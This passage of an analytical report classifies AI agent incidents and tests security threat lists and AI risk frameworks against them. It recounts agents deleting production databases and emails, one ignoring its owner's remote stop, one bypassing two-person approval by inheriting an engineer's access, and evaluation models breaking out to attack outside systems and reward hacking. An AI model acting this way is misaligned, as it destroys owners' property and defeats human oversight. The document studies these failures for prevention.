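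- **Contextual factors** belong to one deployment, such as an unclear task, a missing file or more tool access than the task needs.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

One accident can have factors from all three groups. At PocketOS, the broad token was a contextual factor, and the guess that a deletion would affect only staging was a cognitive error. If training had made the model too eager to finish, that would be a system factor.

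To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. The logs should cover the prompts, the material the agent retrieved, its reasoning and actions. The tool information should include what each tool permits, any errors, and how the agent got access. At PocketOS, a record of how the agent got access would show whether somebody gave it the token or it found the token in a file.

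An organizational cause requires more, because the investigator also has to establish what people believed. In the centrifuge case, the evidence would be:

| What to establish | Record | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent read and did | Activity log | The search result with the minimum price, and the email |
| What it could have done | Tool list and token scopes on the day of the accident | Search of the sales folder; permission to send mail from any address in the department |
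| What had changed | Histories of the model, the host, the ingestion job and the folder | Finance's upload in March |
| What the owners believed | Access requests, design notes and tickets from before the harm | A ticket describing the folder as published price lists |
| Whether a correction would have worked | A disposable copy of the system | The same request, run repeatedly with the file removed |

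Ezell and colleagues' list covers most of this, but not the folder's history or the ticket. Those are in the company's file and ticketing systems, where a model developer usually cannot see them. The company, in turn, may not have the model's full reasoning.

Whoever repairs the settings should export them first, because narrowing a token's permissions can erase the evidence that they were ever broad. Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so if the supplier noticed the discount in June, the provider's record of the April email might be gone.

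Public databases rarely have any of these records because they draw mostly on news stories and voluntary reports. METR has called for independent investigations of serious cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigations would establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active.

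### Recoding nine public records

Applying the three-question test to public records shows how much the missing facts matter. The nine cases below are prominent or test the definition. They are not a representative sample, so their proportions do not estimate a rate.

Two of the incidents come from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. One is OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). In the other, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an agent deleted hundreds of emails and kept going while their owner tried to stop it remotely. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* includes one of Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations and an OpenAI test in which models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The database's *AI agent system users* includes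 an investor whose agent deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup. Halamish and Tokarev describe the other four.

| Record | Cause in the public account | Attacker necessary? | Connection other than believed? | Would correction have prevented the harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent's "autonomous decision" | No | Yes | Yes | Integration accident, with a model fault |
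| Anthropic's research model | The model turned to the internet after failing to reach its target | No | Yes | Yes | Integration accident, with a model fault |
| AWS Kiro outage | The agent decided to delete and recreate an environment | No | Yes, on Amazon's account | Presumably | Probable integration accident |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Reward hacking | No | Disputed | Disputed | Probably a model fault |
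| OpenClaw emails | A malfunction | No | Probably not | Does not arise | Probably a model or software fault |
| Deleted home directory | The agent's mistake | No | Probably not | Does not arise | Probably a model fault |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | The agent exceeded its instructions | No | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |
| New Google Cloud project | The agent acted without authorization | No | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |
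| Sears chat records | An open database | No | Presumably | No known harm to prevent | Latent exposure |

The OECD entry on PocketOS is machine-written, and the OECD says such entries do not represent its official views. The entry refers to a misinterpreted task and an autonomous decision, so someone classifying the accident from that text would blame the model and overlook the token. It also lists real estate as an affected industry, although PocketOS's customers rent out cars.

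The AI Incident Database summary of Anthropic's test has a similar gap. It describes a model that scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets and broke into a real company, but omits the mistaken belief that the network was closed. The second answer became "yes" for both PocketOS and this test only after somebody read documents from the companies involved.

Careful coders could disagree about whether the OpenAI case was an integration accident. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad*, the models found an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI used as a proxy, exploited it to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials and further flaws. The better reading is that the models made the opening themselves, rather than that OpenAI believed the environment was closed when it was not. All large programs have undiscovered flaws, and if each one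 were treated as a mistaken connection, almost any break-in by a model would count as an integration accident.

The OECD record on OpenClaw is less ambiguous, since the owner had presumably meant the agent to have access to the mailbox, and the agent ignored a rule the owner had set. A second coder might point out that the remote stop did not work as the owner expected. If a stop command counts as a connection, fixing that connection would have saved some of the emails, but not the first ones.

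In the cryptocurrency case, a user asked Claude Code to close one trading position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, into another of the user's accounts. This was probably an integration accident if the user believed that the agent's access covered trades but not transfers. If the user knew it covered both, the agent overreached with permissions the user had intended to grant. The final balance would be the same either way, but the user's notes from when they set up the access might show what they believed.

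The cloud project is less certain still, because even the trigger is unclear. A larger exercise should have two people code each record separately, accept "unknown" as an answer, and publish their disagreements with the totals.

### What the law requires

Mandatory reports could supply facts that companies now keep private. However, the main AI reporting laws were written with much larger harms in mind.

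California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
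2. A catastrophic risk comes true. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain dangerous conduct by a model.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

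Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state must publish anonymized summaries every year from January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident. Developers usually have 72 hours to report an incident. According to a governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

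None of the six test cases clearly qualifies under either state's definitions, even setting aside New York's start date. No deaths or injuries were reported, and no loss came near $1 billion. PocketOS and most other companies that use agents also have no duty to report under these laws, because they do not develop frontier models. Anthropic's evaluations come closest, since its models attacked outside systems without approval. But Anthropic attributed this to recklessness and biased reasoning, not to the models deceiving the company, so the fourth definition probably does not apply.

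Even when an incident is reported, the report might not reveal an integration fault. California requires its reporting system to collect the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. IRMI lists the same items for New York. A developer could complete such a report without naming a token, a setting or the person who chose it.

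The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition, given in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The harm can be indirect, so the definition could cover an integration accident.

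The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to *Article 73*. But in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delays many of the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delayed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes for stand-alone systems, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

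None of the six cases would clearly fall under it even after those dates. PocketOS suffered harm to property, and a fault like Copilot's could breach data protection duties, but a coding agent and a general office assistant are not normally high-risk systems. Copilot might count as high-risk if a company used it to screen job applicants.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance explains that Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic's evaluations would most likely be reported this way, if publishing malicious software that 15 outside systems installed counts as serious harm to property. These reports could also provide better evidence of causes, since Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the accompanying code of practice that asks companies for the chain of events and a root cause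 analysis.

### Whether integration faults are common

The public evidence shows that integration accidents happen and that some are serious, but not that they make up a large share of agent failures. Cyera's 188 cases support the weaker claim that many reported failures had no attacker, but those cases also include ones where agents ignored instructions or made mistakes with access their owners meant them to have. Dozens of the cases may well be integration accidents, but nobody has published enough about each one to count them.

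Nobody has shown that these accidents are rare, either. METR's rule excludes most of them, and the rewardhacking.org categories do not show the configuration. An accident as easy to miss as the centrifuge offer would probably never reach a public database.

A company could get a better answer from its own records by classifying every agent incident in order, rather than picking the interesting ones. Suppose it classifies 100, and 30 are integration accidents, 50 are not, and 20 lack the evidence to decide. Integration accidents then make up between 30% and 50% of those 100. If the 100 are treated as a random sample of the company's incidents, sampling error adds about ten percentage points at each end, which widens the range to roughly 20% to 60%. At the average of 54 agent incidents a year that IBM reported, collecting the 100 would take almost two years. Better records from before each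 incident would shrink the undecided group, which adds as much to the width of the range as sampling error does.

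## Testing security threat lists against the cases

A company can sort its own agent incidents using the categories in a threat taxonomy, an organized list of the ways a system can suffer or cause harm. Companies also use these lists to plan defenses. If a list has no category for accidents without an attacker, people who work from it may never look for them.

Two of the best-known lists come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit that ranks software risks. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, last updated in August 2026, covers programs built on large language models (LLMs). The Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out in December 2025. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the LLM list is for models that are one component of an application, and the agentic list is for models that act. OWASP recommends using both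 lists for systems that involve agents.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of "adversary tactics, techniques, and mitigations". Microsoft published a taxonomy of failure modes in agentic systems in April 2025 and added seven more failure modes in June 2026. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) traces ATLAS back to a list of security failures that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organizations drew up in 2020.

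### How the scoring works

The six test cases are the Copilot confidential-mail fault, Google's API keys, the Meta agent's forum post, the PocketOS deletion, the AWS Kiro outage and Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations. For Google, the case is the exposure itself, before any stranger used a key. Each list gets three scores per case:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an entry cover the case with no attacker? | Its wording fits what happened | It fits part of what happened, or fits only on a generous reading | Nothing fits, or every entry that does requires an attacker |
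| Does the list name the organizational cause? | It explains how people came to be wrong about the connection | It names what they got wrong, such as an excessive permission | It names only the result or the model's behavior |
| Does it lead to a control with an owner? | It recommends something that would have prevented the harm, and it is clear who should do it | The control has no clear owner, or might only have reduced the harm | No control fits |

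### PocketOS in full

The PocketOS agent deleted a live database using a token that could do far more than its owner knew. The closest entry in OWASP's LLM list is *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which describes a weakness that permits "damaging actions" after "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". OWASP lists "just a poorly-performing model" as one trigger, so the entry doesn't need an attacker and scores a yes. All scores use the 2025 wording. The entry rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition.

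OWASP names excessive permissions as a cause. That identifies the token but doesn't explain why Crane, the founder, misjudged it, or why Railway's API lacked the delay that its dashboard had, so OWASP scores "partly" on cause. For controls, OWASP recommends minimum permissions and a person's approval for high-impact actions. Approval would have given Crane a chance to stop the deletion. But OWASP allows the approval step to go either in the agent's own software or in the system that receives the command, and at PocketOS those belonged to different companies. OWASP also scores "partly" on controls because it's unclear which company is responsible for that step.

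The agentic list gets the same three scores for different reasons. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses the Replit deletion of July 2025 as its example of the entry Rogue Agents. That deletion had no attacker and closely resembled the one at PocketOS. Identity and Privilege Abuse is a better match for the cause. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) attributes this entry to "weak scoping" and to credentials that pass from one task to another. The recommended controls include narrow tool scopes, approval for each action and tokens tied to one workflow, but no one in particular is responsible for them.

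The entry *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* in MITRE's ATLAS matches the outcome exactly, but its definition begins "Adversaries may invoke an AI agent's tool", so ATLAS scores "no" on the attacker. It also scores "no" on the cause, because the definition attributes the destruction to an adversary's wish to interrupt a service. It scores "partly" on controls. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, pairs the broader technique of tool invocation with access controls on an agent's tools, which might have blocked the command.

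Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) defines Incorrect Permissions as a fault that a "threat actor" uses to get at something forbidden, so the entry fits PocketOS less well than its name suggests. The entry on excessive agency fits better. It describes an agent with "insufficient scoping and direction" that takes actions nobody expected. In the paper's example, a manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, fires the employee.

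The answer is therefore "yes" on the attacker and "partly" on the cause. It is also "partly" on the control. Bryan and colleagues tell developers to give each agent its own identity, so that it can have its own narrow permissions. But Cursor's developers built the agent and Crane created the token, so it is unclear which "developers" were responsible for doing this.

### Results for the six cases

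Each cell gives the scores for attacker, cause and control, in that order, and then the closest entry.

| Case | OWASP, LLM applications | OWASP, agentic applications | MITRE ATLAS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot mail | Partly, no, partly: Sensitive Information Disclosure | No, no, no | No, no, no | Partly, no, partly: Loss of Data Provenance |
| Google API keys | No, no, partly: Unbounded Consumption | Partly, partly, partly: Identity and Privilege Abuse | No, no, no | No, no, no |
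| Meta's forum post | Yes, partly, yes: Excessive Agency | Partly, partly, partly: Tool Misuse; Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | No, no, partly: Tool Invocation | Yes, partly, yes: Excessive Agency |
| PocketOS | Yes, partly, partly: Excessive Agency | Yes, partly, partly: Rogue Agents; Identity and Privilege Abuse | No, no, partly: Data Destruction | Yes, partly, partly: Excessive Agency |
| AWS Kiro | Yes, partly, partly: Excessive Agency | Yes, partly, partly: Identity and Privilege Abuse | No, no, partly: Tool Invocation | Yes, partly, partly: Excessive Agency |
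| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes, partly, partly: Excessive Agency | Partly, no, partly: Rogue Agents | No, no, partly: Tool Invocation | Yes, partly, partly: Insufficient Isolation |

In 10 of the 24 combinations of case and list, an entry fully covers the case without assuming an attacker. None of these involve ATLAS, so the count is 10 of 18 if ATLAS is left out. The control has a clear owner in two combinations. No list explains the organizational cause of any case.

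Some of these scores are debatable. Microsoft's Loss of Data Provenance describes data that loses its classification as it passes between components, so the final filter lets it through. The Copilot fault had a similar result, but the labels on the mail were apparently intact and the filter ignored them. Microsoft had published the entry nine months before its own product failed, so listing a similar failure doesn't guarantee that anyone will test for it.

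The Google keys fit Identity and Privilege Abuse only on a generous reading. The definition includes "unintended delegated scopes", but it concerns agents, and a key on a web page is not an agent. A stricter scorer would mark the agentic list "no" three times. The LLM list gets credit only because, as Invicti reports, its Unbounded Consumption entry calls for spending caps. A cap would have limited the tire shop's bill, but it would not have closed the exposure.

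Both clear owners came from the case of Meta's forum post. OWASP's advice gives the example of an application that posts on social media for a user, and it puts the approval step in the extension that does the posting. At Meta, whoever built the agent's connection to the forum would be responsible for that step. Bryan and colleagues make an agent's developers responsible for limiting its tools. That would be Meta, which developed the agent itself.

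### Why no list explains the cause

None of the 24 combinations gets a yes for organizational cause, but that result depends on a strict rule. Half of them would get a yes if it were enough to name what people got wrong. The distinction matters because knowing what led to a mistake changes the repair. Someone who knows only that the PocketOS token was too broad will replace it, but won't know to check every other token made with the Railway form that misled Crane.

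The entries on these lists mostly describe a system at one moment, when an agent has too much access or an attacker gets in, but integration accidents often depend on a change. Old Google Maps keys became dangerous when a developer enabled Gemini, although nobody had changed the keys.

OWASP comes closest to describing sprawl in an example under Excessive Agency. A team tries out a plugin during development and switches to a better one, but the agent can still use the old one. This forgotten connection requires no attacker. OWASP recommends limiting extensions to the necessary ones but doesn't assign anyone to find leftovers.

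The agentic list also has an entry, Cascading Failures, that can cover accidents with several causes and no attacker, but only if they involve several agents. Sotiropoulos defines it as "a single fault or malicious event" that spreads between linked agents. In one example, a detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, which can happen through hallucination, and other agents shut down parts of the network in response. At Meta, by contrast, the fault passed from an agent to an employee and then to the access settings, and in the Cloudflare outage it passed through a database query and a file.

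The failure modes Microsoft added in June 2026 barely cover accidents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) lists supply chain compromise, goal hijacking, trust escalation between agents, visual attacks on agents that operate a screen, contamination of a session, abuse of MCP and plugins, and disclosure of an agent's internal design. The first six describe attacks. The seventh can happen when a user innocently asks how the agent works, but Microsoft is concerned that the answer helps attackers.

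The source of the evidence explains much of this. The additions draw on a year of red teaming, a kind of testing that finds attacks because Microsoft's staff played the attackers and looked for weaknesses in agents. The 2025 taxonomy had used interviews and a failure mode and effects analysis, a reliability engineering method in which engineers list how each part could fail and trace the consequences. As a result, most of the entries that fit accidents are in the older part of the taxonomy.

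One piece of advice in the 2026 update would help with sprawl. Microsoft tells agent operators to inventory an agent's plugins, MCP servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions along with its code. The laboratory supplier's inventory would include the document search server, but not the folder that the ingestion job copies or the scope of the email token, because Microsoft's list leaves out data sources and credentials.

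### Controls that suit attacks better than accidents

A control against attackers often works against accidents too, since a token with narrow permissions limits the damage from both. An exception is the mitigation that PromptRiskDB reproduces from ATLAS, which recommends that an agent's tools take their access controls from the user or the agent. If the tools have only the user's access, an attacker who takes over the agent can do no more than the user could.

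AWS gave Kiro its operator's permissions, one of the two arrangements the mitigation recommends, and the operator's role was apparently broad enough to delete a production environment. Copilot also used the permissions of the person who asked, and this did not keep labeled mail out of its summaries. OWASP's version is safer because it also limits the agent to the minimum privileges for the task, in addition to having it act for a specific user.

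### Whether an entry needs an attacker

It is unclear whether Identity and Privilege Abuse requires an attacker. Sotiropoulos's definition doesn't mention an attacker, but the example that follows includes one. The definition appears on a slide labeled "Release Candidate", so the final text may differ. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak" access. However, Microsoft's summary of the entry begins with "exploiting delegated trust", and Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also describes exploitation.

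A company using TechRepublic's description of the entry would probably file the Kiro outage under it, but one using Microsoft's might decide that the outage was not a security matter. The table uses Sotiropoulos's definition because it comes from one of the list's leaders. Under Microsoft's description, the agentic list would no longer get a "yes" for Kiro, but it would still get one for PocketOS, which is based on the Rogue Agents entry.

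Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate that entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", so it covers accidents like the Replit deletion. But it leads investigators to examine the agent's character rather than how Replit had set up its customers' databases.

### Where the critics go too far

mrdecentralize (2026), a newsletter on agent security, argues from Cyera's 188 cases that a threat model is "structurally wrong" for agents if it assumes an attacker. As a description of ATLAS, this is fair. As a description of the other three lists, it is too strong. The newsletter itself files those cases under Excessive Agency, which needs no attacker and is now third on the LLM list.

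OWASP has also begun to check its members' opinions against incidents. Invicti reports that the 2026 ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote by practitioners and one quarter to data on 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The voters put prompt injection first, but the incident data alone would have dropped it from the top ten, which OWASP attributes to good defenses. Misinformation, which covers a model's confident mistakes and needs no attacker, was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the data, so including the data raised its rank. The vote and the data both supported the rise of Excessive Agency.

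OWASP took the incidents from public vulnerability databases, which mostly record flaws in software products. A customer's overly broad access token or misfiled price list would not normally appear there. More data from these databases would make the ranking reflect product flaws more accurately but would reveal little about integration accidents.

Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, wants security teams to assume that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled" (OWASP, 2026), and failing includes accidents. But when OWASP (2025) launched the agentic list, it wrote in its press release that the highlighted threats "showcase how attackers can subvert agent capabilities". People at OWASP evidently differ in emphasis, so a reader's impression of the lists may depend on which announcement they saw.

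### Comparing the scores with the registry

The Agent Incident Registry is an outside check on half of the table. Enkrypt AI sorts each incident into one of its own 17 categories and maps those categories to OWASP's agentic list and ATLAS, but not to OWASP's LLM list or Microsoft's taxonomy.

This mapping connects accidents as well as attacks to ATLAS, because one category can contain both. If one agent deletes a database by mistake and another does so on an attacker's orders, the two events can share a category and therefore an ATLAS label. This is consistent with the column of noes for ATLAS, because the label only identifies the most similar technique. A case would still need an adversary to meet MITRE's definition.

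Enkrypt AI marks safety failures in a separate field, which would be unnecessary if the OWASP and ATLAS labels reliably showed whether there was an attacker. This is indirect support for the low scores on the attacker question. The registry can't be used to check the other two scores, because it does not code what the owners believed or who was responsible for a safeguard.

A stronger check would have two people score all 24 combinations separately, using the full text of each list. They would probably disagree most about the combinations scored "partly".

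### Whether accidents belong on a threat list

The obvious defense of ATLAS is that it is meant to describe adversaries, and that accidents belong to reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping systems working. A list of attacks is useful because attackers adapt and reuse methods. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks that defenders use to rehearse attacks from ATLAS, such as prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Defenders can't rehearse a forgotten token that way, because there is no opponent whose next step they could predict. Adding every kind of mistake would make the list longer and less useful for its purpose.

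This defense succeeds for ATLAS. MITRE states the list's purpose plainly, so the "no" results for ATLAS are a reason to use a second list rather than a fault in ATLAS. The defense is weaker for the other lists. Bryan and colleagues define a security failure as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, without mentioning an attacker, and half of their taxonomy covers safety. OWASP uses an accident to illustrate Rogue Agents. When a list includes some accidents, readers have reason to expect it to include the others too.

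The defense also depends on a reliability team reviewing the cases the security team leaves out. That is plausible for the Kiro outage, since a service went down and AWS investigated. PocketOS lost its data and its service, so a reliability engineer would take an interest in that case too, but a company of that size may not have one.

In the other four cases, no service stopped working. Copilot produced its summaries, Google's keys gave access to Gemini, Meta's forum accepted the post and Anthropic's models reached the internet. A team watching for outages and error messages would have had little reason to investigate. These cases illustrate Leveson's point that a reliable system can still be unsafe.

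People from several fields reviewed those four cases. Meta treated its case as a serious security incident although it had no attacker. Anthropic reviewed its evaluations after a disclosure by OpenAI, and the second diagnosis came from an assessment of the models' alignment. Microsoft's engineers repaired Copilot and announced the fault in an advisory. Security researchers found the Google keys. So security teams already handle some accidents, regardless of what their threat lists cover.

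Some official guidance accepts this. An AWS review guide for agents lists, among its security practices, monitoring for false information that one agent stores and others then treat as fact. OWASP is less certain. Its *General controls*, from a separate guide to AI security, recommends a program to make sure that "all AI initiatives are known and under control". This program is the organizational control missing from the four lists, and it makes the whole organization responsible. But OWASP concedes that "one could argue that this control is out of scope for cybersecurity".

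The Google case shows the risk of drawing the boundary there. If security teams handled only attacks and broken software, Google's first reply to Truffle Security, that the behavior was intended, would have been correct, and someone else would have had to handle the report. A reliability team would have found no fault, because the keys worked.

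## Testing AI risk classifications and the case for catastrophe

OWASP, MITRE and Microsoft wrote their lists mainly for people who defend particular systems. Researchers and governments also use broader classifications that try to cover every kind of harm from AI. Most of these have a category for accidents, but it fills the gap in the lists only if people can use it to trace an accident to its cause and to someone who can fix it. We can check this on the six test cases with the same three questions about the attacker, the organizational cause and the control.

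### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, plans to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. They divide the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
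- **Mistakes:** a short sequence of the system's outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know that it would.
- **Structural risks:** several people, organizations or AI systems together cause harm that no change to one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented.

Google DeepMind (2025) called mistakes "accidents" when it announced the paper. The structural category goes back to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2019 that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out the ways AI changes the world around it. Dafoe also co-wrote the DeepMind paper.

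Integration sprawl may itself be a structural risk, since no single team can stop it, but the definition of structural risk excludes almost every integration accident. An accident counts as an integration accident only if correcting a connection would have prevented it, and that usually means changing one system's controls. In the centrifuge case, one setting in the ingestion job would have kept the price file away from the agent. Most integration accidents therefore belong under mistakes.

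Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid. The agent has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage. An accident investigator would want to know why the agent lacked that information. Perhaps nobody had connected it to the maintenance records, or its copy of them had stopped updating. The paper's definition of a mistake covers both possibilities without distinguishing them, and the only driver it gives for the whole area is the complexity of the real world.

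The boundary between mistakes and misalignment depends on what it means for a system to know something. Shah and colleagues use a broad definition, in which a system "knows" about a cause of harm if the cause lies in the system or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. The harm is a mistake if the cause lies in surroundings that nobody told the system about. Their example is a system that tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral.

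By this standard, the PocketOS deletion was both. The agent guessed wrong about what the volume contained, which was a fact about its surroundings, but its readiness to delete something without being asked came from the model. Shah and colleagues expect such mixed cases and recommend combining the remedies for each area.

The paper excludes mistakes because they involve no adversary. Standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The paper concedes that this is partly because "severe" is a very high bar. It also excludes structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer cannot create alone.

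This is a reasonable way for a laboratory to divide its work, but it assumes that somebody else does the safety engineering. Shah and colleagues also point out that examining a model can be enough to detect misalignment, whereas judging the risk of mistakes requires looking at how people have deployed it. A laboratory cannot see which tokens its customers have left on disk. The companies that connect the agents therefore have to do this work, and several of the test cases show that some had done little of it. Testing before release would not always have been enough either, since old Google Maps keys became dangerous years after their owners had any reason to test them.

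The paper briefly lists four remedies for mistakes: more capable AI, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, "shields" that check whether an action is safe, and gradual deployment. A shield could have blocked the PocketOS deletion, but Cursor, Railway or PocketOS could each have built it. The second line of defense against misalignment treats the AI as an untrusted insider and limits what it can access, which might also limit the damage from mistakes.

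### The International AI Safety Report and the MIT repository

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science of AI risk with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Integration accidents belong under malfunctions, because "systemic" refers to effects on jobs and human autonomy, not to computer systems that fail together.

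The chapter on malfunctions puts attacks in a separate box, so the rest is clearly about unintended failures. It lists five kinds of reliability problem: hallucination, basic reasoning failure, failure on unfamiliar inputs, failure in using tools, and conflict or poor coordination between agents. None of them covers access that someone set too broadly. The closest example, under tool use, is an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool.

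| Case | Google DeepMind's four areas | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot mail | Partly, no, partly: mistakes | Partly, no, partly: reliability in general |
| Google API keys | No, no, no | No, no, no |
| Meta's forum post | Partly, no, partly: mistakes | Partly, no, partly: hallucination |
| PocketOS | Yes, no, partly: mistakes and misalignment | Yes, no, partly: tool use |
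| AWS Kiro | Yes, no, partly: mistakes or misalignment | Yes, no, partly: tool use |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Yes, no, partly: misalignment | Partly, no, partly: reliability in general |

Each cell gives the scores for attacker, cause and control, in that order. An entry fully covers the case without an attacker in five of the 12 combinations, the same share as for the four security lists (10 of 24). The two broad classifications do worse on organizational causes. They never include what people got wrong, such as an excessive permission, while the security lists at least did so in half of their combinations.

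Google's keys fit neither classification, because both start from the behavior of an AI system, and a key on a web page was dangerous before any AI had done anything with it.

The scores are low partly because Bengio and colleagues cover only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and overly broad tokens are an old problem. They also make no policy recommendations, so it would be unfair to expect them to assign owners. Their chapter on risk management does mention methods that could uncover an organizational cause. These include fishbone diagrams, which trace an incident back to its root causes, and system safety analysis, which looks for hazards in how components, people and their surroundings interact. Leveson's methods are a kind of system safety analysis. A company that started from the chapter on malfunctions would have to find these methods on its own.

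The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from many earlier frameworks, is the clearest example of a classification that includes accidents without explaining them. One of its two schemes codes each risk by whether a person or an AI caused it, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. An integration accident fits easily, usually as an unintentional human act after deployment. But an overly broad token, a misfiled price list and a typing error would all get the same code, although each needs a different fix.

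### Permissions that outlive their reasons

Three papers from 2026 go further and include organizational causes among their categories. The one with the most evidence, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, is about how people and agents work together. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied pairs of agent skills) collected 695 incidents from two public repositories and grouped them into 12 failure modes, which they developed by reading the news reports behind each incident.

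One of the 12, "overextension of delegated authority", is almost a definition of a forgotten permission, in which somebody grants access for a purpose, circumstances change, and nobody renews, narrows or withdraws the grant. Wang and colleagues assigned 44 of the 695 incidents to it, including the Kiro outage and Copilot's continued access to cached GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private. By their account, AWS required two people to approve a production change, but Kiro got around this by inheriting an engineer's elevated access, which gave it the engineer's place in the procedure as well as the permissions.

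This explains how a control can fail even when every login is valid, which none of the security lists explain. But accounts of the Kiro outage differ on its cause and whether the change needed a second approval.

The 44 incidents include more than integration accidents. One is a lawsuit over recordings by Apple's Siri assistant, which Apple settled without admitting liability. PocketOS appears elsewhere, as an example of a failure that left people no time to intervene, although one incident can have several failure modes. Wang and colleagues warn that their numbers describe the public record and do not measure how common each failure is. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 needed a new category.

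### Failures that belong to no team

Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, starts from the engineering manager's position. Policy frameworks set goals for an organization and threat lists describe attacks, but neither specifies who should own a problem. Iyer sorts failures into six clusters. Four cover security, privacy, autonomous action and unannounced changes. The other two are organizational. The ownership cluster includes incidents for which no one is responsible and alarms that reach people without the authority to act. The boundary cluster covers failures in which one team's AI produces uncertain results and another team's system treats them as exact.

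Iyer then scores how well a team could handle each failure. Detection, containment and escalation each get 0, 1 or 2 points, and a total of 2 or less counts as low. The centrifuge accident would get a low score of 2. It would get 0 for detection because no alarm would have gone off when finance moved the price file. It would get 1 for containment because somebody could have removed the file by hand, and 1 for escalation because finance and the data team could have worked out together whose problem it was.

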